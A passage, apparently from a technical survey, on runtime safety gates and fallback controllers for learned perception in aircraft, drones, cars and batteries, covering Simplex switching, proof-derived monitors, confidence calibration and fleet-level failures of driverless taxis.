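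Scrivens concludes that such gates should verify instead of classifying. I would draw the line elsewhere, because his own ball test is also a classifier. It computes one number from the parameters and compares it with a threshold. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe changes exist inside the ball, so the assumption of overlap is false there. The important distinction is whether someone can identify an entirely safe region, by any method.

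### What carries over to a fixed gate

The impossibility doesn't apply directly to a gate on a taxiing aircraft, because the gate does not judge changes to its own network and doesn't need to work for an infinite number of steps. Scrivens lists short deployments with a generous risk budget among the exceptions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies even less. It proves that no procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else when the proposals are arbitrary programs that may refer to the gate. A gate that computes one score per image in a fixed time is outside the scope of that proof.

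The single-step inequality carries over to confidence gates because its proof does not involve self-modification. For a gate, δ is the miss rate and TPR is the share of cases within the network's competence in which the gate lets the network act. If the scores for cases inside and outside that competence overlap everywhere, a gate with a miss rate of zero never lets the network act.

When both groups' scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, Scrivens's formula for the best possible gate gives the following figures. Separation is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, and AUROC measures how well the scores rank one group above the other at that separation.

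| Separation | AUROC | Competent cases in which the gate acts, at a 1% miss rate | At a 0.1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

The robot perception scores that Gaus and colleagues tested had an AUROC of about 0.67 on one dataset, which corresponds to a separation of 0.6. At a 1% miss rate, a gate using such a score would let the system act in only about 4% of the cases that the network could handle.

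A designer can move down the table by finding a better score, as long as the image contains the necessary information. If it doesn't, as with the slipped camera mount, the gate needs another sensor.

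## Whether a triggered gate reaches a safe state

A bound on missed triggers covers only events up to the trigger. The switching and arrival claims cover what happens afterward, and engineers can prove much more about them.

### The Simplex design

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* sets out the Simplex design, which combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted controller that is simple enough to verify, and a small switch between them. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, written under Sha, describes Simplex more broadly as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system is as safe as one and has the features of the other.

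*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Bubble sort is slow but easy to verify, while a faster program may be too complex to verify. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter anything, and then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

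An engineer cannot check a steering command for correctness in this way, but can check where it would take the machine. Sha's switch rejects a command if it might take the machine outside the region that the trusted controller can stabilise, and accepts all others, good or bad. He gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which had a new and complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller using Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

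The safety proof depends on a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states that break no safety limit and from which the trusted controller keeps the system recoverable forever. The proof assumes that the machine starts in such a state. In each cycle, the switch computes every state that the proposed command could lead to before the next check. The command goes ahead only if all of them are recoverable. Otherwise, the trusted controller acts instead, which by definition keeps the machine recoverable. Either way, the machine is in a recoverable state at the next check, so the same argument applies to the next cycle.

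This proof requires only that the untrusted controller issue a command and that the switch check the command's effects. It therefore holds whether the controller is a neural network, picks commands at random or is designed to cause harm.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a common form of the check, in which a state x is recoverable if xᵀPx < 1 for some matrix P. The states that pass form an ellipsoid. For a taxiing aircraft p metres from the centre line and turned θ degrees away from it, the condition might be (p/6)² + (θ/20)² < 1. At 3 m and 10 degrees the sum is 0.50, so the untrusted controller may act. At 5 m and 15 degrees the sum is 1.26, so the state is outside the region.

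The switch has to act before the sum reaches 1, because the aircraft keeps moving between checks. If the sum can rise by at most 0.2 in one cycle, the switch must hand over to the fallback at 0.8. A smaller region is safer but makes the fallback take over more often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce these takeovers for a path-following robot. They compute regions for several trusted controllers in advance, and the switch then assembles the region that fits the current conditions.

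### What a learned score takes away

A confidence gate checks a score instead of the physical state, so the proof needs the additional premise that whenever the score passes the threshold, the aircraft is in a recoverable state and will stay in one until the next check. This premise is about the network, and the best available evidence for it is usually statistical.

Suppose the aircraft is 5 m from the line and turned 15 degrees away when a shadow causes an error in the network's output without lowering its confidence score. A switch that reads the true position hands over control because 1.26 is greater than 0.8, but a confidence gate lets the network keep steering.

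Reading the aircraft's state helps only if the measurement is independent of the network, because a switch that used the network's own position estimate would repeat the network's errors. Cofer's aircraft therefore gets its position from GPS, inertial sensors and a conventional program that detects edges and patterns in the image. It slows or halts depending on its current position and where it would come to rest. The network's confidence monitor has a smaller role, helping the aircraft recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT. If the confidence score is wrong, the network may regain control too early, but the position monitors can stop the aircraft again.

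Designers need a confidence gate when no independent measurement is available. In the taxiing simulation by Sinha and colleagues, an aircraft without its camera can measure only its speed, so the switch cannot check the aircraft's position. The trigger then has only a statistical guarantee, but the designer can still prove what happens after the gate triggers.

### Proving that the switch hands over

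The switching claim is easier to prove than the detection claim because the switch has very few states. A score can take any value between 0 and 1, but only its side of the threshold matters. Suppose the switch follows these rules:

| Latest score | If the learned controller has control | If the fallback has control |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, at or above the threshold | Leave it in control | Add 1 to a count, and return control when it reaches 5 |
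| Fresh, below the threshold | Switch to the fallback | Reset the count to 0 |
| Missing | Switch to the fallback | Reset the count to 0 |
| Stale (from an image over 0.2 seconds old) | Switch to the fallback | Reset the count to 0 |

There are four kinds of score, two controllers and five values of the count (0 to 4), which makes at most 40 states. A model checker can work through all of them and every possible transition. The property to prove is

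at every step: if the latest score is not both fresh and passing, the fallback has control.

These rules satisfy it. The proof covers every sequence of scores, however long, but the code also has to match the model.

A gate's code can behave differently from the model used in a proof when the score is invalid. A programmer might write "if the score is below the threshold, switch to the fallback". If the network divides zero by zero, its score becomes NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is below the threshold always gives false, so the learned controller stays in control without a valid score. The programmer can fix this by letting the learned controller act only if the score is at or above the threshold. A proof would miss the bug if its model assumed that every score is either below the threshold or at or above it.

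Stale scores are just as dangerous. If the perception program crashes after writing a score of 0.97 to memory, the switch may read that passing score in every later cycle. Checking the score's age solves this, provided the clock keeps running after the crash.

The proof also assumes that the switch runs. Sha requires that the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted software and that the trusted software always runs on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system freezes, the switch and the fallback may freeze too. Sha's collaborators were working on putting the trusted controller on its own programmable chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

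Every cycle has to meet its deadline, so the average running time is a poor guide. The switch built by Jäger and colleagues took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case measured, which was still less than a tenth of their control period. However, these experiments do not prove that no cycle will ever take longer.

A gate can also switch controllers too often. If the threshold is 0.50 and the scores alternate between 0.49 and 0.51, a gate without the count of five switches with every image. Jäger and colleagues describe the same effect, called chattering, in safety filters, which adjust unsafe commands instead of switching controllers. Small fluctuations near the boundary turn the filter on and off, which wears out the machinery and makes the motion jerky.

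The count delays only the return to the learned controller. Requiring at least a second between any two switches would also prevent chattering, but if the score dropped just after a return, the learned controller would stay in control for almost a second. The model checker would report this as a violation.

Switching can make a machine unstable even when both controllers are stable on their own. Suppose each switch can double the machine's deviation from its path, measured on the new controller's scale, and each controller halves the deviation every 2 seconds. If the switches come 1 second apart, the deviation can grow by 41% per switch. If they come 3 seconds apart, it shrinks by at least 29%. Engineers therefore prove that a minimum time passes between switches, or that the deviation falls with each one. Such a proof works for switching among trusted controllers but not for switching back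 to a learned one, because nobody has proved how fast a learned controller reduces the deviation.

The system can also blend the two commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. This makes the motion smoother, but conflicting commands can cancel out. If the learned controller steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the fallback steers 10 degrees right, the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle when the two are weighted equally.

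### Monitors derived from proofs

A finite-state model shows that the fallback takes over but leaves out the vehicle's motion. Differential dynamic logic covers both the takeover and the motion, because its programs can contain decisions as well as differential equations. The formula [α]Q means that Q is true after every possible run of program α.

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, used this logic at NASA to prove a general rule for Simplex systems, with a computer checking each step. The learned controller may run while a condition M holds, and the monitor checks M at least every T seconds. To prove that a safety property S always holds, the engineer chooses a handover condition G and proves three things:

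1. At the start, S is true, and so is either M or G.
2. Every run of the learned controller with these checks keeps S true and ends with M or G true.
3. From any state in which G is true, the fallback keeps S true however long it runs.

In an example from Slagel and colleagues, a vehicle has to stop before a wall. They treat the learned controller as a black box and assume only that it never accelerates by more than a stated amount. If the monitor checks too rarely, the vehicle can go from a state that passes the check to one in which braking can't stop it in time. They report that they discovered the limit on T, the time between checks, while working on the proof.

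For a confidence gate, M would be the condition that the score passes the threshold. The second step would then require a premise about the network that nobody can prove, namely that while the score passes, the learned controller never enters a state the fallback cannot handle.

Slagel and colleagues also describe a safe return to the learned controller. It requires a condition N that implies M, stays true under the fallback, and is one the fallback can bring about. A high score alone would not be enough, because M must still protect the vehicle after the return.

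Engineers can also derive the monitor's code from the proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) does this with a method called ModelPlex. The engineer first proves a formula of the form P → [α*]Q, which means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after any number of cycles of the model α. ModelPlex then turns the model into an arithmetic test that checks whether some run of the model could produce the observed change, and it also produces a proof that the test is correct.

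In the simplest model, a car on a straight road either accelerates at a rate A or coasts. The controller monitor checks that the command is one of these two, and the model monitor checks the resulting motion. If the car accelerates for a time t from a speed v and a position p, its new speed should be v + At and its new position p + vt + At²/2. With A = 2 m/s² and v = 10 m/s, the car should be moving at 11 m/s after half a second and should have travelled 5.25 m. A measured speed of 10.2 m/s fails the test, perhaps because the wheels are slipping. Real sensors are never exact, so a practical monitor needs tolerances.

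The translation from proof to monitor can continue down to machine code. *A Formal Safety Net* (2019) reports this for a ground robot that follows waypoints. The monitor comes from a proof in differential dynamic logic, and the guarantee holds for the machine code even if the controller is untrusted. This closes the gap between the verified model and the running program, a gap that also affects proofs about neural networks.

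When the model monitor fails, however, the fallback also loses its guarantee. If the car is on ice, the proof that braking will stop it in time relies on a model that no longer describes the road. In this case, Fulton and Platzer let the learning system try actions outside the verified set, and they train it to return to conditions that the model describes. They also assume that the system can observe its whole state directly, which an aircraft that finds the centre line by camera cannot do.

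### Exact checks protect against any proposer

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to plans several steps long, for tasks that include managing a household battery and deciding which power stations to run. An untrusted source, such as a language model, proposes a sequence of actions. A trusted program simulates the sequence and cuts it off before the first action that would break a constraint. The sequence can be shortened further if it is too expensive according to a learned estimate of future costs. If no actions are left, a trusted solver supplies the next one.

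By their Proposition 1, every action the system carries out is feasible, whatever the source. The proof is that each action comes from either the source or the solver and has passed the same check either way. In tests, a language model with 12 billion parameters broke the battery's constraints in 98% of episodes when it acted directly, and in none when the system checked its actions. An attacker with full knowledge of the system also failed to get an infeasible action past the check. The attack only removed the time savings, because the solver had to produce every action.

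Proposition 2 explains why the check has to be exact. Suppose a battery may hold at most 100 units, and a proposed action would take it to 101. An exact check rejects the action, but a learned check accurate to within 2 units may estimate 99.5 and accept it. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the learned component only to judge cost. If its estimate is wrong, the system wastes money but stays within the battery's limits.

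The proposition applies to learned checks without a safety margin. A proved limit on the estimate's error would allow a sound margin, but coverage would fall, as it does with the certified gates of Delattre and colleagues. For most confidence scores, nobody has proved such a limit.

The result depends on an exact simulation and a known starting state. A battery controller has both, because it keeps track of the charge. The result also assumes that the trusted solver can supply a safe action in every reachable state. That assumption is essentially the claim that a triggered gate reaches a safe state, and it can easily be false for a moving vehicle.

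### A correct switch and a late stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its gate triggers. The brakes take effect after 0.5 seconds and then slow the car at 3 m/s². The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m.

If the road is clear for only 40 m, the car hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s, or about 20 km/h. The gate triggers and the switch works correctly, but the claim that the car reaches a safe state is false.

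The calculation is slightly optimistic because it assumes constant speed during the delay. The learned controller still has control for part of that time and might accelerate. If it accelerated at 2 m/s² for the full half second, the car would reach 16 m/s and need 50.4 m to stop. A proof has to assume the worst command the learned controller could give before the fallback takes over.

Waiting for repeated failures before triggering adds to the delay. The check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet aborts only after several failures in a row. At ten images per second, waiting for five failures instead of one adds 0.4 seconds, or 6 m at this speed. The switch of Jäger and colleagues took 4 milliseconds in the worst case, which would add only 6 cm.

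A faster gate would help, but slowing down earlier helps more. At 14 m/s, the same car stops in 39.7 m, just within the clear distance. At 7.5 m/s, it stops in 13.1 m. The car's speed before the trigger determines whether the fallback can work. The designer therefore has to restrict the learned controller before there is any sign of trouble.

### Keeping a way out without the camera

Sinha and colleagues build this restriction into the normal controller with model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the vehicle to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and plans again. Their version, Fallback-Safe MPC, always plans one sequence that continues the task and another that reaches a recovery set without using the camera.

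A recovery set comes with a rule π_R that keeps the machine inside it. The rule may use only measurements that still work when the camera's estimates fail. If x is the machine's state, g(x) the remaining measurements, w a disturbance such as wind, and f the function that gives the next state, then X_R is a recovery set if

f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) is in X_R for every x in X_R and every w within known limits.

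Every state in the set must also satisfy the safety constraints. For a drone, the set could be every state in which it is on the ground and not moving, and the rule could be to leave the motors off. The drone doesn't need to detect obstacles to stay in that set.

The fallback plan has to work for every position and heading consistent with the current estimate. Suppose a taxiing aircraft has to stay within 6 m of the centre line. The network estimates that the aircraft is 2 m off the line and pointing straight ahead, with errors of up to 1.3 m and 7 degrees. In the worst case, it is 3.3 m off and turned 7 degrees outwards. That leaves 2.7 m of sideways room, so it would reach the limit after rolling 2.7 / sin 7° ≈ 22 m. If it can brake to a stop in 20 m, the plan is acceptable. If the network estimates that the aircraft is already turned 5 degrees outwards, the worst case is 12 degrees and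 the aircraft would reach the limit after only 13 m, before it could stop. The controller must slow down or steer back before the aircraft reaches that state.

Both plans begin with the same action, so when the controller carries it out, it also completes the first step of the fallback plan. If the monitor triggers in the next cycle, the rest of the fallback plan still works, and the controller follows it. The controller made that plan in the previous cycle, before the bad image arrived.

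Their Theorem 1 states that the machine respects all its constraints at all times if three conditions hold. The controller must find a valid pair of plans at the start, the monitor must not trigger in the very first cycle, and the estimation error must stay within its bound until the monitor triggers. The proof relies on the controller always being able to build a new valid fallback plan from the old one, even if it finds no better plan. After one step, it can drop the first action of the old plan and add one application of the recovery rule at the end. The old plan ends with the machine in the recovery set, and the rule keeps it there.

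The theorem makes no assumption about how bad the camera's estimates become after the trigger. But it does not cover missed triggers, so their probability has to come from calibration, as described in "Statistical bounds on missed triggers and where they stop holding". It assumes that the fallback measurements are accurate, that disturbances stay within their limits, and that someone has found a recovery set. For vehicles with complicated dynamics, Sinha and colleagues solve the planning problem only approximately, by sampling possible futures, and the sample may miss the worst one.

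The method's introductory example is a delivery drone that relies on a camera to avoid obstacles. If the camera fails, the drone can fall back on landing, but it must not land on trees or roads. In a simplified simulation, the drone has to cross a road 2 m wide, and the recovery set is the ground on either side. At first, the drone keeps a landing plan for the near side. It slows down until it finds a plan that reaches the far side, and only then crosses. A comparison drone flies normally, looks for a landing plan only after the camera has failed, and lands on the road.

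The right fallback can also be to climb instead of land. In a second simulation, the drone lost its vision during a landing, and its fallback was to climb away into open space. A controller without this fallback crashed into the ground. Both simulations gave the drone a perfect monitor, so they tested only the control half of the method.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) relaxes the requirement for an exact model of the machine. The system learns a model of how the machine moves and estimates that model's uncertainty. It allows a learned action only if, with high probability, a backup controller could then return the machine to a known safe set within N steps. The proof adds up the risks of all the steps, so a longer run allows less risk at each step. Like Simplex, this method needs no assumptions about the learned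 controller. The safe set and the backup controller must still be available in advance.

### Cars that stopped in the wrong place

In these proofs, the designer decides which states are safe. Many designs use a stationary vehicle as the safe state, but accidents and breakdowns involving driverless taxis show when a stationary vehicle is unsafe.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 m. In a recall notice to the US road-safety regulator that November, Cruise attributed the pullover to its collision-detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was.

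The trigger here was a detected collision, not low confidence, but the car misjudged the type of collision and so chose the wrong fallback. Stopping out of traffic is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, the fallback depended on information that was not reliable after the fault. If a system chooses between two fallbacks, its developers need evidence that it chooses correctly, as well as evidence that its gate triggers correctly.

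The December 2025 blackout in San Francisco comes closer to a failure of confidence gates. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

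Asking for confirmation is a form of abstention, and the fallback is a human helper. This works only if few cars need help at the same time. Suppose 500 cars share 40 helpers, and each request takes half a minute, so the helpers can answer at most 80 requests a minute. If each car drives for 10 minutes between requests, about 24 helpers are busy at any time and cars wait very little. If a blackout cuts the interval to 2 minutes, the helpers can keep only 160 cars driving, while 40 are getting help and 300 stand in the road, each waiting nearly 4 minutes. This can happen even if every gate works as designed and each car's rate of abstention is reasonable on its own.

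The mass stop of driverless taxis in Wuhan in 2026 is more likely to have come from a fault in something the cars share, such as a server, a network connection or a software update, than from a confidence trigger. Cars on different streets receive different images, so their confidence scores would not normally drop together unless something changed across the city, as in a blackout. A shared fault can stop all the cars at once, and tests on a single car's gate would not reveal this risk because the gate may not be involved.

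A stopped car can endanger people outside it. San Francisco's fire department complained to California regulators in 2023 that driverless cars had stopped in the way of its engines and crews. Such a delay can harm someone in a burning building even if the car's passengers are safe. A model that counts the car as safe once it has stopped without hitting anything omits this harm.

One remedy would be to adapt the drone's rule for crossing a road, so that a car enters a junction only if it has a plan for leaving it that works without a clear view of the signals or a helper's answer. The recovery set would then contain parking spaces and wide verges, but not junctions, fire-station exits or narrow streets. The car would be more cautious, and would sometimes wait at a junction that it could have crossed safely. A recovery set that works for one car can still fail for a fleet, because the plans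 of 300 cars that stop together may all rely on the same stretch of kerb.

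## Checking the whole control loop with the gate in it

Each guarantee so far covers one part of the system, but someone approving the aircraft needs to know the chance that a whole run ends off the taxiway.

Engineers can get that figure by adding up bounds for the parts. They can also analyse the loop as a whole, in which each estimate steers the aircraft and so changes the next image.

### Adding up the chances of failure

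Suppose engineers have proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway while the network's errors stay within the tolerated bound, and that the switch always obeys the score. A run can then fail in three ways. The gate may miss an excessive error, it may trigger too late for the fallback to help, or the fallback may fail although it took over in time. The chance of failure is at most the sum:

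P(failure) ≤ P(missed trigger) + P(late trigger) + P(failed fallback).

This holds even if the three events are related, because any overlap only makes the sum too high.

Suppose the network's error exceeds the bound in 2% of runs. The gate misses 5% of these errors and catches another 2% of them too late. It also gives a false alarm in 10% of runs, so the fallback takes over in at most 12% of runs, and it fails in 1% of takeovers. Missed errors then occur in 0.10% of runs, late catches in 0.04%, and fallback failures in at most 0.12%. The total is at most 0.26%, or about one run in 385.

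Most of the fallback's failures here follow false alarms. If a stricter threshold halves the missed triggers but doubles the false alarms, the first term falls to 0.05% and the third rises to 0.22%. The total is then 0.31%, so the bound gets worse even though the gate catches more errors.

All three chances must refer to the same operating conditions. Suppose the engineers measured the fallback's 1% failure rate on dry tarmac, but the rate is 10% on wet tarmac, and three quarters of takeovers happen in rain. The fallback then fails in 7.75% of takeovers, the third term becomes 0.93%, and the total is 1.07%, four times the original figure. The engineers can avoid this mistake by calculating the sum separately for each kind of weather and weighting the results by how often that weather occurs.

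Statistical uncertainty adds up in the same way. If each of the three bounds holds with 95% confidence, the engineers can be only 85% confident that all three hold.

### The TaxiNet loop as a Markov chain

The sum relies on a proof that tolerated errors are harmless. Păsăreanu and colleagues don't need such a proof because they track the errors through the control loop. Their model divides the width of the taxiway into five bands (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and has three headings (left, straight and right).

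They first sorted their 11,108 images by the aircraft's true position and heading and counted how the network classified them. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 (67.5%) as "straight", 2,139 (30.4%) as "left" and 148 (2.1%) as "right". These shares replace the camera and the network in the model, so whenever the model's aircraft points straight ahead, the estimate is "left" with probability 0.304. A similar table covers position.

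A simple controller turns each pair of estimates into a command to go straight, turn left or turn right. The command then moves the aircraft. For instance, an aircraft on the centre line that turns right ends up in the right-hand band, pointing right. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight, these probabilities produce a command to go straight only 61% of the time, and a needless right turn (27%) or left turn (12%) otherwise. The aircraft can leave the taxiway in as few as three moves. It turns right needlessly (26.6%), then twice goes straight when it should turn back (19.9%, then 17.2%), a sequence with a probability of 0.91%. The same sequence to the left has a probability of only about 0.006%. The network recognises a left heading 96% of the time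 but a right heading only 52% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues think this difference may be due to the position of the camera.

The gate in this study is a yes-or-no check instead of a score with a threshold. A program used 5,554 separate images to search the network's internal values for rules that predict an excessive error. One rule matched 755 of the images, and the network's error was excessive on all of them. The gate rereads the camera when an image matches a selected rule, and aborts after M matches in a row.

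The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of each bad outcome. The query for leaving the taxiway is

P=? [F (cte = −1)],

where F means "eventually" and −1 marks a position more than 8 m from the line. Similar queries cover a heading error above 35 degrees and an abort. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the results instead of listing them, but their published code determines the figures:

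| Moves | Off the taxiway, no gate | Off the taxiway, with gate | Heading above 35°, no gate | Heading above 35°, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 7.1% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 29 | about 21% | about 14% | about 25% | about 13% |

The published code sets M at 10, and the abort probability is then about one in a million over 30 steps.

The gate helps, but the loop is still far from safe, partly because the gate accepts many bad estimates. The network's average heading error is 7.86 degrees over all images and 6.39 degrees over those the gate accepts, although the rules were meant to catch errors above 5 degrees. The failure rates are not forecasts for the real aircraft, because the model is so coarse that a single turn command moves the aircraft across a whole band.

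The model also leaves out the fallback. An abort ends the run, even if the aircraft is near the edge of the taxiway and pointing outwards. The analysis therefore covers missed triggers and their consequences but assumes the arrival claim.

### How certain the error rates are

The probabilities in the tables are estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the final results, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the gate than without it.

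These calculations are much harder than the original ones. PRISM needs less than 0.1 seconds for the longest horizon in the table, while FACT could not get beyond three moves in two hours. Even then, it had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading was classified as "right", but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. In a smaller test with two moves, including such errors barely changed the interval.

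FACT also produced inconsistent intervals for the abort probability. They should widen as the confidence level rises, but they did not always do so. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that FACT's optimiser cannot handle such small probabilities.

### Rereading the camera in persistent rain

The abort probability depends heavily on M. In the check, 82.1% of images pass and 17.9% fail. With M = 3 and independent images, the chance of an abort in any one step is 0.179³, or 0.57%, so about 44% of 100-step runs would abort. With M = 10, about 0.0003% of 100-step runs would abort.

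The pass rate varies with the aircraft's heading. The gate passes 78.7% of images with a straight heading and 94.8% of those with a left heading. An aircraft that pointed straight throughout would abort in 62% of 100-step runs with M = 3.

Independence is a bigger problem. If an image fails because of rain on the lens, the next one will probably fail too. Suppose one run in ten takes place in steady rain, in which a third of images pass, and that 87.5% pass in dry weather. The overall pass rate is still 82.1%. Treating images as independent within each kind of weather gives these abort rates over 100 steps:

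| | M = 3 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores the weather | 44% | 0.0003% |
| Dry runs | 18% | Practically 0 |
| Rainy runs | Practically 100% | 83% |
| All runs | 26% | 8% |

With M = 10, the true abort rate is more than 20,000 times the predicted rate. If the network can handle this rain, the extra aborts are false alarms, and they affect most of the rainy runs.

If the network cannot handle the rain, the missed triggers are worse. The check rejects two thirds of the rainy images, but the chance that all ten rereadings fail is only 1.7%. The gate therefore lets the network act at 98% of steps and takes 58 steps on average to abort. Rereading makes sense for a brief glitch, but in steady rain it gives bad images more chances to pass.

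Errors on accepted images can also persist. Among images that pass the check and show a straight heading, the network outputs "left" for 25%. If these errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 1.6%. If they come from lighting that lasts for the whole run, the probability could be as high as 25%, and the aircraft would keep turning the same way.

A designer could add the weather to the chain's state, with a separate table of error rates for each kind of weather and probabilities of changing from one kind to another. This would require enough labelled images from each kind of weather.

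### Deriving what perception has to get right

The analysis can also run in the opposite direction, starting from the requirement that the aircraft stay on the taxiway and deriving what the network must get right. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet.

One method removes the camera and network from the model and lets the estimates take any value. A program finds every state in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far, then works backwards to find the estimates that lead there. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees the model's aircraft stays safe, so a network that breaks it can let the aircraft fail.

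The assumption permits some errors in the network's estimates. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and turned more than 11.66 degrees to the right. The network may estimate a position near the centre line if its heading estimate is still to the right, or a straight heading if its position estimate is still to the right. In both cases the controller correctly turns left. The method derives the tolerated error, and with it the competence boundary, from the controller and the aircraft's motion, so the designer doesn't have to choose a figure such as 5 degrees or 1.0 m. The project's industrial partner uses these conditions to help write requirements for the network.

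A version of the assumption that refers only to estimates can serve as a run-time monitor. It has seven states with three bands of position and 301 with 101 bands, in each case equal to the number of combinations of position and heading that the model's aircraft can reach. The monitor in effect calculates where the aircraft must be from its known starting point and the commands it has received, then aborts if the next estimate would produce a dangerous command.

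Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to confirm that, with this monitor, the aircraft in their model never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. But they found that the chance of an abort tends to 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. With the error rates in their published code and position divided into three bands, the monitor would abort about 45% of runs within nine moves.

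The guarantee holds for any camera, network and weather, because it allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. But it depends entirely on the model of the aircraft's motion. If the nose wheel slips during a turn, the monitor calculates the wrong position and may allow a command that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

### Confidence that a proof still applies

A safety proof for a control loop holds only under its assumptions, such as a limit on sensor errors. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents CoCo, a framework that estimates at run time the probability that these assumptions hold. A gate could use this estimate as its score.

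Engineers first prove the loop safe under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption, calibrate its confidence on past data, and combine the confidences. If the proof needs two assumptions, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives 0.72.

Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities gives the exact probability that all of them hold only if they are independent. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, gives the example of an underwater vehicle in murky water. A blurred sonar image can make the vehicle miss an obstacle, see one that isn't there, or misjudge its distance, so several assumptions may fail together. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time, both hold 81% of the time when they are independent, 90% when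 they always fail together, and 80% when they never do. The product is therefore too low for assumptions with a common cause of failure. Wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous with two redundant sensors, of which only one has to work, because it overestimates reliability. If each sensor works 90% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time when they fail independently, but only 90% when murky water always blinds both at once.

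CoCo's main theorem bounds the average gap between the combined confidence and the true chance of safety by e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The term e₁ bounds the chance that a real run is safe when the model cannot reproduce it, e₂ bounds the chance that a run of the model is safe when it breaks the assumptions, and e₃ is the average calibration error of the combined monitor. The first two count as errors because the confidence would be low even though the vehicle was safe, which would cause false alarms in a gate.

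A second theorem is more useful against missed triggers. If the combined confidence never overstates the chance that the assumptions hold by more than e, it never overstates the chance of safety by more than e either. This result doesn't need e₁ or e₂, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework in simulation on an underpowered car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%, so broken assumptions were a good warning of failure. The product of the monitors' outputs ranked safe cases above unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle, better than either monitor alone.

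These scores are still weak for a gate. At an AUROC of 0.82, if the scores are bell-shaped, a gate that misses 1% of unsafe cases would let the system act in only about 15% of safe ones. The systems were also overconfident in places. When Ruchkin and colleagues grouped the cases by confidence, the confidence in the worst group exceeded the observed frequency of safety by an average of 18 percentage points for both systems. Penalising overconfidence during calibration fixed this for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The earlier position paper leaves open whether a vehicle should respond to low confidence by aborting its mission or trying to recover.

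### Reachable positions with measured error bounds

Reachability analysis calculates every position the machine could occupy at each step, given its possible starting points and a limit on the estimation error. If none of these positions is unsafe, every run in which the estimation error stays within the limit is safe. A single limit for the whole course has to be large enough for the place where the error is largest, so the set of possible positions grows quickly and soon reaches a wall.

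Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the course into regions and record the largest error in each region on every calibration run. They then use conformal prediction to compute a separate error bound for each region, which has a small chance αᵢ of being exceeded during a run. By the same addition rule as before, the chance that any bound is exceeded is at most the sum of the αᵢ.

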